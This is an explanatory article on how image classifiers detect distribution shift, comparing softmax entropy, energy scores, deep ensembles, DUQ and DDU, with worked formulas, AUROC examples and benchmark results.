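# Detecting distribution shift with DUQ, DDU, softmax entropy and deep ensembles

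## What shift detection asks of a classifier

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled training pictures and tend to make more mistakes on pictures unlike them. A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data the classifier receives in use. The cause may be a dirty lens, nightfall, or an object that fits none of the labels. Shift detection gives each label an uncertainty score, which should be high for unfamiliar inputs and low for familiar ones. A person can then check the labels with high scores, or a program can withhold them.

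Without such a score, an ordinary classifier gives little warning, because it returns a label for any input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

### From an image to an entropy

The input $x$ is a grid of pixel values. The network's layers transform it in turn, and just before the final layer they have reduced it to a list of numbers, the feature vector $f(x)$. In ResNet-50, a common network with 50 layers, that list has 2,048 entries. Nobody assigns the entries a meaning, but training pushes images of one class towards similar lists. The final layer then computes a raw score for each class $c$, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

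$$z_c = w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c$$

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The class with the largest probability becomes the label. How evenly the probabilities spread over the classes is their entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.271 + 0.344 + 0.217 = 0.832. Entropy for three classes ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log 3, about 1.099, when all three are equally likely.

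Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability to 0.867 and cuts the entropy to 0.441, so a modest change in the logits can look like a large gain in confidence after the softmax. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because the common factor cancels. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and they must sum to one over the listed classes, which leaves no way to assign probability to "none of these". The nearest substitute is a uniform output, but *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) points out that ordinary training does not teach a network to give one for unfamiliar inputs.

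### Two kinds of uncertainty and four scores

A classifier can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 3 and an 8. More training digits will not settle which one it is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. A digit classifier has this kind of uncertainty about a photograph of a shoe, even a clear one, because its training set contained nothing like it.

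Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained networks on a mixture of clear and deliberately ambiguous digits, then tested them on pictures of clothing. Softmax entropy separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones. For the clothing, it could be anywhere from low to high, and it could differ between networks trained on the same data. High softmax entropy is therefore a more reliable sign of ambiguity than of unfamiliarity.

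The definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are not settled. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the features available to it. For example, a smudged digit might stop being ambiguous if the classifier also received the rest of the postcode. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, find no universally accepted definition of either kind. They add that good shift detection does not prove that an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is correct, and that even a perfect estimate may detect shift poorly.

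Four ways of computing a score recur throughout the literature on this problem:

- Softmax entropy is simply $H(p)$ from one ordinary network.
- A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed with five members as the default, averages the probabilities of networks trained from different random starts, and its score is the entropy of the average or the members' disagreement.
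- DUQ, or deterministic uncertainty quantification, which van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced, replaces the softmax with one centre point per class and scores an input by its distance to the nearest centre.
- DDU, or deep deterministic uncertainty, the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps the softmax for labelling and scores an input by how densely the training data fill the region around its feature vector.

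DUQ and DDU need one pass through one network, while a five-member ensemble needs five. DUQ and DDU also constrain the network during training to limit feature collapse, in which it maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) objects to all of these methods, arguing that neither high uncertainty nor a large distance in feature space is the same as coming from another distribution. It adds that larger models and more data do not remove this mismatch. The ambiguous 3 supports the point about uncertainty, since it is a familiar input with high entropy. Whether the mismatch does much harm depends on the shift and on what the user wants from the score.

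### What can shift, and by how much

Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution, and inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution, or OOD. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) places OOD inputs on two separate axes, usually called semantic shift and covariate shift. Semantic shift introduces new classes, as when a bicycle appears in the input to a system that has no bicycle class. If the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when the system runs at night, the shift is covariate.

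Papers differ on whether an altered image counts as OOD. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, hold that it does not, because a good classifier should still label a blurry dog as a dog. On that view, flagging the image is a false alarm. Flagging it can still be useful because the classifier may well be less accurate on altered images. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives this reason for wanting a detector for images taken at night.

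Outdoor scenes often change appearance gradually. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested this in a driving simulator, with networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Their training images had the sun overhead, at 90°. They lowered it to 15° in steps of 5°, then to −5° in steps of 1° because the scene changes sharply around dusk, and they increased the rain in four steps. No single frame separates familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones, so a user needs a score that rises as the network's labels get worse.

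Inputs from new classes are called near OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far OOD if they plainly differ from it. For a classifier of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. *COOkeD* (2025) describes near OOD images as shifted only in meaning, and far ones as shifted in appearance as well. A detector can therefore succeed on far OOD images by responding to colour or texture, without detecting that the class is new. With 1,000 training classes, the boundary is hard to draw by meaning, so for ImageNet Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The finding that detectors do worse on near OOD images in that benchmark is therefore partly a result of how the test sets were grouped.

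The same few datasets supply most of the experiments.

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grey, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing |
| FashionMNIST | Grey images of clothing and shoes in ten classes |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing |
| CIFAR-100 | The same numbers of images as CIFAR-10, spread over 100 classes |
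| SVHN | Colour photographs of the digits in house numbers |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Reduced photographs from 200 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet | About 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes |
| CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C, ImageNet-C | Corrupted copies of the original test or validation images, at severities 1 to 5 |

To test whether a classifier detects new classes, researchers train it on one dataset and use another as the unfamiliar data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues paired FashionMNIST with MNIST and CIFAR-10 with SVHN. Some pairs need cleaning first. For example, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny-ImageNet images that overlapped with the CIFAR data.

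*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the "-C" sets. They use 15 corruptions from four families: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severities, so every image has 75 corrupted versions, which are only for testing. *SwordBench* (2026) still uses ImageNet-C but leaves out severity 5, because corruption that strong often hides the object, which makes it doubtful that the image still belongs to its class.

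### Three tasks for one score

People put an uncertainty score to work on three tasks, and each has its own definition of a correct answer.

- Flagging images from another dataset: the score should be higher for, say, SVHN digits than for CIFAR-10 test images.
- Flagging corrupted images: it should be higher for a foggy or noisy picture than for a clean one.
- Ranking errors: it should be higher for pictures the classifier labels wrongly than for those it labels correctly, whatever their origin.

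In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel posed error prediction and OOD detection as two related problems. Postels and colleagues explain why a method that solves one does not necessarily solve the other. A detector can tell whether a picture comes from SVHN without any reference to the classifier, but whether a predicted label is wrong depends on the classifier, since two networks can fail on different pictures.

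Suppose a network correctly labels 90 of 100 clean photographs and 90 of 100 slightly blurred ones. A score of 1 for every blurred photograph and 0 for every clean one detects the blur perfectly, but it is useless for ranking mistakes above correct answers, because half of the 20 mistakes and half of the 180 correct answers have a score of 1.

The standard measure for all three tasks is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The positives are the unfamiliar images when the task is to flag another dataset, and the wrong answers when it is to rank errors.

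Suppose four familiar images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and four unfamiliar ones score 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. That makes 16 pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar image. The unfamiliar image at 0.3 scores higher than two familiar ones, the image at 0.6 scores higher than three, and those at 0.8 and 0.9 score higher than all four. The unfamiliar image therefore scores higher in 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 13 pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. A tie would count as half a pair.

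The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare an entropy with a distance or a density despite their different units. For the same reason, the digit classifier that gave noise an average probability of 91% could still be useful. Real digits mostly received even higher probabilities, and in the same experiment Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90 for telling the noise from the digits. However, the AUROC does not give a threshold for raising an alarm, and it does not account for how rare the positive cases are.

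Measured this way, the scores rank differently on different tasks. Postels and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones on clean and corrupted test images. Softmax entropy reached 0.782 and DDU only 0.673. In experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, however, DDU had beaten softmax entropy at telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN. The two groups used different networks, which could account for some of the reversal but hardly all of it, because Postels and colleagues also tested their own networks on OOD detection and found the single-network methods competitive there.

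Two papers from 2026 offer similar evidence. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at detecting MNIST digits but worse at ranking its own errors. They used a different score for each task, so the result is better evidence about training than about any single score. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that techniques tuned for OOD detection generally do less well at finding a classifier's mistakes.

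Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50 networks. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at withholding the answers most likely to be wrong, but a deep ensemble clearly beat it at detecting far OOD images. The first result alone would give little reason to use the extra networks.

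## Using softmax entropy or a five-network ensemble

Softmax entropy takes almost no extra computation, because a classifier already computes class probabilities to choose a label, and one more line of code turns them into $H(p)$. The method needs no retraining or extra data, so it also works on a network that somebody else trained. A more elaborate detector is worth using only if it performs enough better to justify the extra work.

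That margin is often small. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) examined how well softmax confidence, meaning either the largest class probability or the entropy, tells familiar datasets from unfamiliar ones. They put its AUROC at 0.75 to 0.99, depending on the datasets and the network, and report that methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05.

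### What the entropy can register

Softmax entropy is high when the largest logits are close together. This happens near a decision boundary, the surface in feature space where two classes are equally probable. Training puts ambiguous images there. If half the digits of a certain shape are labelled 3 and half are labelled 8, the network minimises its loss by giving each class a probability of 0.5. This is why softmax entropy is a good measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

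Suppose a user sets the entropy threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass. Pearce and colleagues work out that an unfamiliar image is then flagged only if its feature vector is closer to a decision boundary than those of roughly 95% of the training images. An image can therefore be far from all the training data and still have very low entropy, if its feature vector lies deep inside the region assigned to one class. To flag an image, a density score such as DDU's only requires the feature vector to lie outside the clusters that the training classes form.

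### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that inputs far from the training data can receive high-confidence predictions in almost every direction. Their theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), including ResNets. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

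The argument has three steps:

1. Each ReLU is either on or off for a given input. With the pattern of on and off units held fixed, the whole network reduces to one linear function per class, $z_c = v_c \cdot x + a_c$. The patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides.
2. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and later return to it. Since there are finitely many, the line must eventually enter a region and stay there.
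3. From that point on, each logit equals $\alpha\,(v_c \cdot x) + a_c$. The gap between the largest logit and every other one grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the softmax pushes the leading class towards a probability of 1.

Suppose the leading logit grows by 0.3 for each unit of $\alpha$ and the only other logit by 0.2, with equal constant terms. The gap between them is then $0.1\alpha$, so the leading class has a probability of 0.731 at $\alpha = 10$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 50$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 100$. As $\alpha$ grows, the input becomes less like anything in the training set, but the softmax entropy falls almost to zero.

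The theorem requires that no two classes share the same linear part $v_c$ in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to soften probabilities, only delays the effect. A radial basis function (RBF) network avoids it because its logits are sums of terms that decay with distance from the training points. Hein and colleagues prove that, far from those points, such a network gives all classes nearly equal probabilities. DUQ's output layer uses a similar decay, but with distances between feature vectors instead of images.

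Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by an increasing factor until the network gave one class a probability of 99.9%. The median factor over 10,000 trials was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the resulting inputs are not valid images, because they contain values above the maximum for a pixel. The theorem assumes that inputs can be scaled without limit, so it does not directly apply to images. Even when the researchers capped the values at the maximum, more than 98% of the capped inputs still had a top probability above 95%. This is a real failure, but the inputs are unusual, because capping noise after multiplying it by 8.1 sets about 88% of the values to the maximum and leaves a nearly white picture.

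Results were milder on ordinary unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 network had an average top probability of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on SVHN and 0.825 on noise. The last two figures are far too high for inputs that belong to none of the ten classes, but they are still lower than 0.949, and the AUROC for detecting SVHN was 0.850. When Hein and colleagues adjusted the noise images to raise the network's confidence, the average top probability reached 1.000 and the AUROC fell to 0.035, which means the network nearly always gave the noise a higher top probability than the real photographs.

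### The defence of softmax confidence

An AUROC of 0.850 is surprising because networks aren't ordinarily trained to be less confident on unfamiliar images. Pearce and colleagues attribute it to two side effects of training.

How well softmax entropy detects distribution shift depends partly on how the classes are arranged in feature space. Under simplifying assumptions, the loss is lowest when the final layer's weight vectors have equal lengths and spread out evenly, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between any two of the $K$ vectors. Three classes then lie 120° apart, and ten classes about 96°. Trained networks come fairly close to this arrangement, which leaves a large region of low confidence between the classes. To test whether the arrangement matters, researchers fixed the final weights in various positions and trained the rest of a small network on three MNIST digits. Accuracy was about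 99.5% every time, but only the even arrangement and freely trained weights gave a high AUROC for distinguishing the digits from FashionMNIST images.

The other side effect is filtering. A deep network learns to keep whatever distinguishes its training classes and to discard the rest. An unfamiliar image rarely contains those distinguishing patterns, so it tends to produce a shorter feature vector, or one that points in an unusual direction. Both lower the confidence. If the weight vectors have length 1 and the arrangement is even, and if the feature vector makes the same angle with every class except the leading one, the largest probability is

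$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\left[-\lVert f(x)\rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)\right]}$$

where $\lVert f(x)\rVert$ is the length of the feature vector and $\theta$ its angle to the leading class's weight vector. With ten classes, a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.9, the formula gives 0.9996. Halving the length lowers this to 0.946. If the cosine also drops to 0.5, the probability is 0.702.

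To test the filtering idea, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, then fed it $2^{27}$ random patterns, about 134 million. The patterns with the highest confidence in each class were noisy but had features that resembled the corresponding digit.

Pearce and colleagues also use this to answer Hein and colleagues. Papers often illustrate softmax overconfidence with points on a plane, where confidence keeps rising away from the data. With only two input numbers, there is nothing to filter, and the obvious way to make an outlier is to magnify a training point, as the theorem does. Photographs have bounded pixel values, and they are usually unfamiliar because they show something else. The reply is convincing for images from unrelated datasets, but it does not cover inputs chosen to fool the network, which Pearce and colleagues explicitly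 exclude.

They then measured how much of the remaining error comes from the softmax. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and each time treated the other four as unfamiliar. Softmax entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.884, and a density score computed from the same feature vectors had 0.926. They attribute the gap of 0.042 to the softmax, because some unfamiliar images landed in regions of high confidence and ambiguous training images already occupied part of the low-confidence region. They attribute the remaining 0.074, the shortfall from a perfect AUROC of 1, to feature collapse, which they call feature overlap. If a familiar and an unfamiliar image have the same feature vector, no score that depends only on that vector can separate them.

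The second figure is reliable only if the density estimate was accurate, because any error in the estimate would also count as feature collapse. The figure also varied widely, from 0.005 for MNIST to 0.175 for CIFAR-100. Adapting a network trained on ImageNet to small datasets almost removed both problems, with a mean AUROC of 0.995 for entropy. However, those datasets included satellite images, pets and bean leaves, which are easy to tell apart.

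Pearce and colleagues studied datasets with few ambiguous images, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues based their criticism of softmax entropy largely on data with many, so their conclusions are compatible. High entropy is unusual when the training images are clear, which makes it a useful sign of distribution shift, but if the dataset already contains many ambiguous images, high entropy may mean only that the input is another ambiguous image.

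### The energy score

The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and that level may help to detect unfamiliar images. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

Higher energy means a less familiar input. For the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, the energy is −2.41. Adding 100 to each logit changes the energy to −102.41 but does not change the softmax entropy. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN digit with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

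The average benefit is smaller than this pair suggests. Over six unfamiliar datasets, with a network trained on CIFAR-10, energy raised the mean AUROC from 0.909 to 0.919 compared with the largest softmax probability. The improvement was greater at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, where the share of unfamiliar images also accepted fell from 51% to 33%. On SVHN and on a set of textures, the softmax score still had the higher AUROC. Liu and colleagues argue that energy tracks the probability density of the inputs. One reason for caution is that the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so training does not directly control the overall level of the logits, on which the energy score relies.

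### Training and averaging five networks

Entropy and energy both depend on where one network happens to place an unfamiliar image. A deep ensemble asks several networks instead. The procedure of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues is short:

1. Create five copies of one architecture and give each its own random starting weights.
2. Train each copy separately on the entire training set, shuffling the images in a different order for each.
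3. Run a new image through all five networks and average their probabilities class by class: $\bar p_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,c}$, with $M = 5$.
4. Choose the class with the largest average as the label, and compute an uncertainty score from the five sets of probabilities.

The usual classification loss needs no change. The original recipe also had an optional step that trains on slightly perturbed images.

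Older ensemble methods often trained each member on a different random sample of the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this and got worse results. Such a sample, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct images, and neural networks benefit from more data. The members also don't need different samples to differ from each other, because a neural network's loss has many separate minima, and different initial weights and image orders are enough to lead training to different ones. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes that the original experiments used 5 to 15 members. Five were already clearly better than a single network, and going beyond ten added little.

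Averaging the networks' predictions also improves classification accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Mukhoti and colleagues measured 80.3% for single networks and 82.8% for ensembles of five. Some of an ensemble's advantage in any comparison may therefore come from its higher accuracy.

### Splitting the entropy in two

The entropy of the averaged probabilities, the predictive entropy, can be high for two reasons. Every member may be unsure, or the members may be sure of different answers. Subtracting the members' average entropy isolates their disagreement, the mutual information:

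$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}}$$

The name comes from information theory. In the idealised version, $I$ is how much learning the true label would tell you about which network to believe. If all the networks predict the same probabilities, the label doesn't help you choose between them, and $I$ is zero. $I$ is never negative, because the entropy of the averaged probabilities is always at least as large as the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions.

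With two classes, one probability per member is enough to work out every term.

| Members' probabilities for class A | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.183 | 0.510 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.677 | 0.016 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

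In the first three rows, the average probability is 0.5, so the predictive entropy is log 2, or 0.693, the maximum for two classes. In the second row, four members predict 0.99 or 0.01 and have an entropy of 0.056 each, and the fifth has an entropy of 0.693. The average of the five is 0.183. Subtracting this from the predictive entropy gives a mutual information of 0.510, which measures how much the members disagree. The third row has the same pattern of votes, but its members' predictions are less confident, so the mutual information is close to zero.

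People usually read the first row as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate this with five networks trained on points along a line, where each point had one of two labels. The labels were mixed near −4 and 4, and the inputs between −2 and 2 were unfamiliar. Predictive entropy was high in both kinds of region, but mutual information was high only where the inputs were unfamiliar.

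Real ensembles do not cleanly separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses the mutual information of five networks to decide which scans to withhold from automatic triage. It describes this measure as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and does not claim to separate it fully from aleatoric uncertainty. Five networks are only a small sample of the many that training could have produced.

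### What disagreement implies about a single network

Mukhoti and colleagues use the decomposition to argue that one network's softmax entropy is an unreliable guide to epistemic uncertainty. Their Proposition 5.2 compares two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Suppose the ensemble disagrees more about $x_1$, by a margin of more than $\delta$, while the two predictive entropies differ by at most $\epsilon$:

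$$I(x_1) > I(x_2) + \delta, \qquad |H(\bar p(x_1)) - H(\bar p(x_2))| \le \epsilon$$

Then at least one member $m$ satisfies

$$H(p_m(x_1)) < H(p_m(x_2)) - (\delta - \epsilon)$$

The proof uses the fact that average member entropy equals predictive entropy minus mutual information. Moving from $x_2$ to $x_1$ raises the predictive entropy by at most $\epsilon$ and the mutual information by more than $\delta$, so the average member entropy must fall by more than $\delta - \epsilon$. The entropy of at least one member must fall by at least as much as the average.

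In the table, let $x_1$ be the unfamiliar image in the second row, on which the members disagree, and $x_2$ the ambiguous familiar image in the first. The ensemble's predictive entropy is the same for both. Four of the five members have an entropy of 0.056 for $x_1$ and 0.693 for $x_2$, so each alone would rank $x_2$ as more uncertain. The fifth gives both images the same score. Anyone who trained only one of these networks would probably get the wrong order and see no sign of the error.

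The result is correct but narrow. It guarantees a reversed ranking only when $\delta$ exceeds $\epsilon$, and it does not identify which member reverses the pair or how many others do. The ranking is also wrong only by the standard of the ensemble's mutual information. If mutual information is a poor guide to unfamiliarity, the single network's ranking may be better.

The result requires inputs with similar predictive entropy, a condition Mukhoti and colleagues leave out when they restate it in words. To see how it fails otherwise, suppose all five members give a clear familiar image a probability of 0.99, and give an unfamiliar one 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The mutual information is 0 for the familiar image and 0.294 for the unfamiliar one. Yet every member has an entropy of 0.056 on the familiar image and at least 0.325 on the unfamiliar one, so all five rank the pair correctly.

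Many comparisons on standard benchmarks resemble this last case because most of the familiar images are clear, so the proposition is consistent with softmax entropy's respectable AUROCs there. But it also implies that one network's entropy can't reliably separate unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones, at least where an ensemble's disagreement does separate them. Mukhoti and colleagues add that not every architecture will behave this way.

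### When total entropy detects shift better

Gillis and Trappenberg distinguish the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that summarises them. An ensemble is a method, so its user still has to choose a measure. In several experiments, predictive entropy detects shift as well as mutual information or better, although mutual information seems the more natural choice because it removes the uncertainty due to ambiguity.

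One explanation, from Mukhoti and colleagues, is that when the familiar images contain little ambiguity, mutual information removes little from predictive entropy, and high predictive entropy already points to an unfamiliar image. Their ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, which has little ambiguity, fit this account. The choice between the two scores made little difference there. Against CIFAR-100, predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.921 and mutual information 0.913. Against Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 0.901 and 0.909.

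It mattered more in a larger test in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022). Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine unfamiliar datasets, which ranged from similar ImageNet classes to medical images and noise.

| Score | Mean AUROC over nine sets |
|---|---|
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 0.835 |
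| Softmax entropy of one network | 0.860 |
| Average member entropy | 0.881 |
| Predictive entropy of the ensemble | 0.882 |
| Average member energy | 0.902 |

Disagreement among five networks, measured by mutual information, detected shift less well than the entropy of a single network. Xia and Bouganis attribute this to how the ensemble's entropy decomposes. Most unfamiliar images already gave the individual members high entropy, and members with high entropy cannot disagree by much. In the third row of the worked example, the votes are split, but the mutual information is only 0.016.

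ImageNet-O, the exception, supports this explanation. It consists of unfamiliar images selected because a ResNet classified them confidently. On these images the ensemble members were individually more confident, their disagreement became visible, and mutual information was the best score. Mukhoti and colleagues also found that mutual information beat predictive entropy on ImageNet-O, using ensembles of three ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The AUROCs were only 0.555 and 0.512, respectively, so neither score was of much practical use.

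Xia and Bouganis explain the benefit of an ensemble without relying on disagreement between its members. They argue that each member can detect shift on its own and that the members make different mistakes, so averaging their scores cancels some of the errors. Average member entropy contains no disagreement term, and it did almost exactly as well as predictive entropy. Averaging energy, a better score, did better still. If Xia and Bouganis are right, a user who can run five networks should first look for the best score for one network and then average it across all five.

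Later evidence is mixed. Hofman and colleagues found that an ensemble scored with a measure of epistemic uncertainty clearly beat a single network on far OOD images. Two of their far OOD image sets also appear in the 2022 test, but they trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 200, which may account for part of the difference. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a test in which an ensemble of five networks was trained on the records of intensive-care patients and then given those of newborns. Mutual information detected the change with an AUROC of 0.752, against 0.701 for the largest averaged probability. Hospital data tend to be noisier than CIFAR-10, so this result fits the explanation based on ambiguity, but it comes from one trained ensemble.

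Average values can make disagreement look more useful than it is. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found that a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-100 had, on average, 3.2 times as much mutual information on CIFAR-10 images as on familiar ones. A few extreme scores can produce a ratio this high even if most scores for the two sets overlap. In the hospital experiment, a score based on the variance between members had a higher ratio than mutual information (2.72 against 2.32) but a slightly lower AUROC.

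Predictive entropy is therefore the safer default when the training images are clear, while mutual information becomes more attractive when many of them are ambiguous. Mutual information also helps when unfamiliar inputs tend to make individual networks confident, though users rarely know this in advance.

### When the members make the same mistake

No choice of measure helps if all five networks respond to an unfamiliar image in the same way. The last row of the worked example could describe a clear picture of a cat, or a picture of a fox that every member labels "cat" with a probability of 0.99. In both cases the mutual information is zero and the predictive entropy is 0.056. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, explains that an ensemble never compares the new input with the training inputs. The members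 will disagree on an unfamiliar input only if they happen to extrapolate differently, and whether they do has to be tested.

The five networks are likely to extrapolate alike because they share an architecture, a loss and every training image, and differ only in their random initialization and the order of the data. If ear shape is enough to separate cats from the other training classes, all five may learn to use it and ignore the features that distinguish a fox from a cat, in which case adding more networks would repeat the error.

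A user with labelled images from a plausible shift can measure how often ensemble members make the same mistake. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines average wrong agreement as the share of comparisons in which two members give the same wrong label. Five members form ten pairs, so three images give 30 comparisons. If 12 of them are wrong agreements, the value is 0.4. For images from a new class, every label is wrong, so the measure equals the rate at which members agree.

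Training can also make ensemble members' predictions more diverse. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) tests this on satellite images with several output heads on one network, which takes less compute than separate networks. Heads trained with the ordinary loss can make highly correlated predictions. Adding an objective that rewards disagreement away from the training data raised the AUROC of mutual information by 2.05 to 2.72 percentage points on four unfamiliar datasets, with similar accuracy on familiar images. The heads then detected shift better than five separate networks on all four datasets with one of the two architectures, and about equally well with the other.

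## Training features that keep unfamiliar inputs apart

Unlike an ensemble, DUQ and DDU use feature vectors to compare each new input with the training data. They can therefore detect an unfamiliar input only if the network gives it different features from the familiar ones. Ordinary training does not require this and sometimes rewards mapping different inputs to similar features.

### How a network loses a difference

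To explain feature collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues describe a toy problem in which each input is a pair of numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from occasional random flips, so the best possible classifier outputs the sign of $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$.

The input (1, 1000) is unlike anything in training because its second number is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean. But if the network has reduced each input to the single feature $f(x) = x_1$, then (1, 1000) and the ordinary input (1, 0) both have the feature 1, and any score computed from that feature is the same for both.

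It is less clear that a detector should flag this input at all. If the two numbers are medical measurements, an extreme $x_2$ deserves attention even though it never affected the label. If $x_2$ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the network should ignore it. The training data could be identical in both cases, so someone who knows the application has to decide which differences matter.

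Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that accurate classification may be harder for a network that must preserve differences unrelated to the label. When designers know that a difference is irrelevant, they can build that knowledge into the network. For example, convolutional layers treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image.

### Limits on shrinking and stretching

One remedy for feature collapse is to limit how much the network can change the distance between any two inputs $x$ and $x'$. A bi-Lipschitz constraint sets a limit in each direction:

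$$K_L \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \;\le\; K_U \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

If $K_L$ is above zero, two different inputs can never have the same features. The upper limit, $K_U$, keeps the features smooth, which helps the network generalise, as *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains. The upper limit alone would not prevent collapse, because a network that gives every input the same features satisfies it for any $K_U$.

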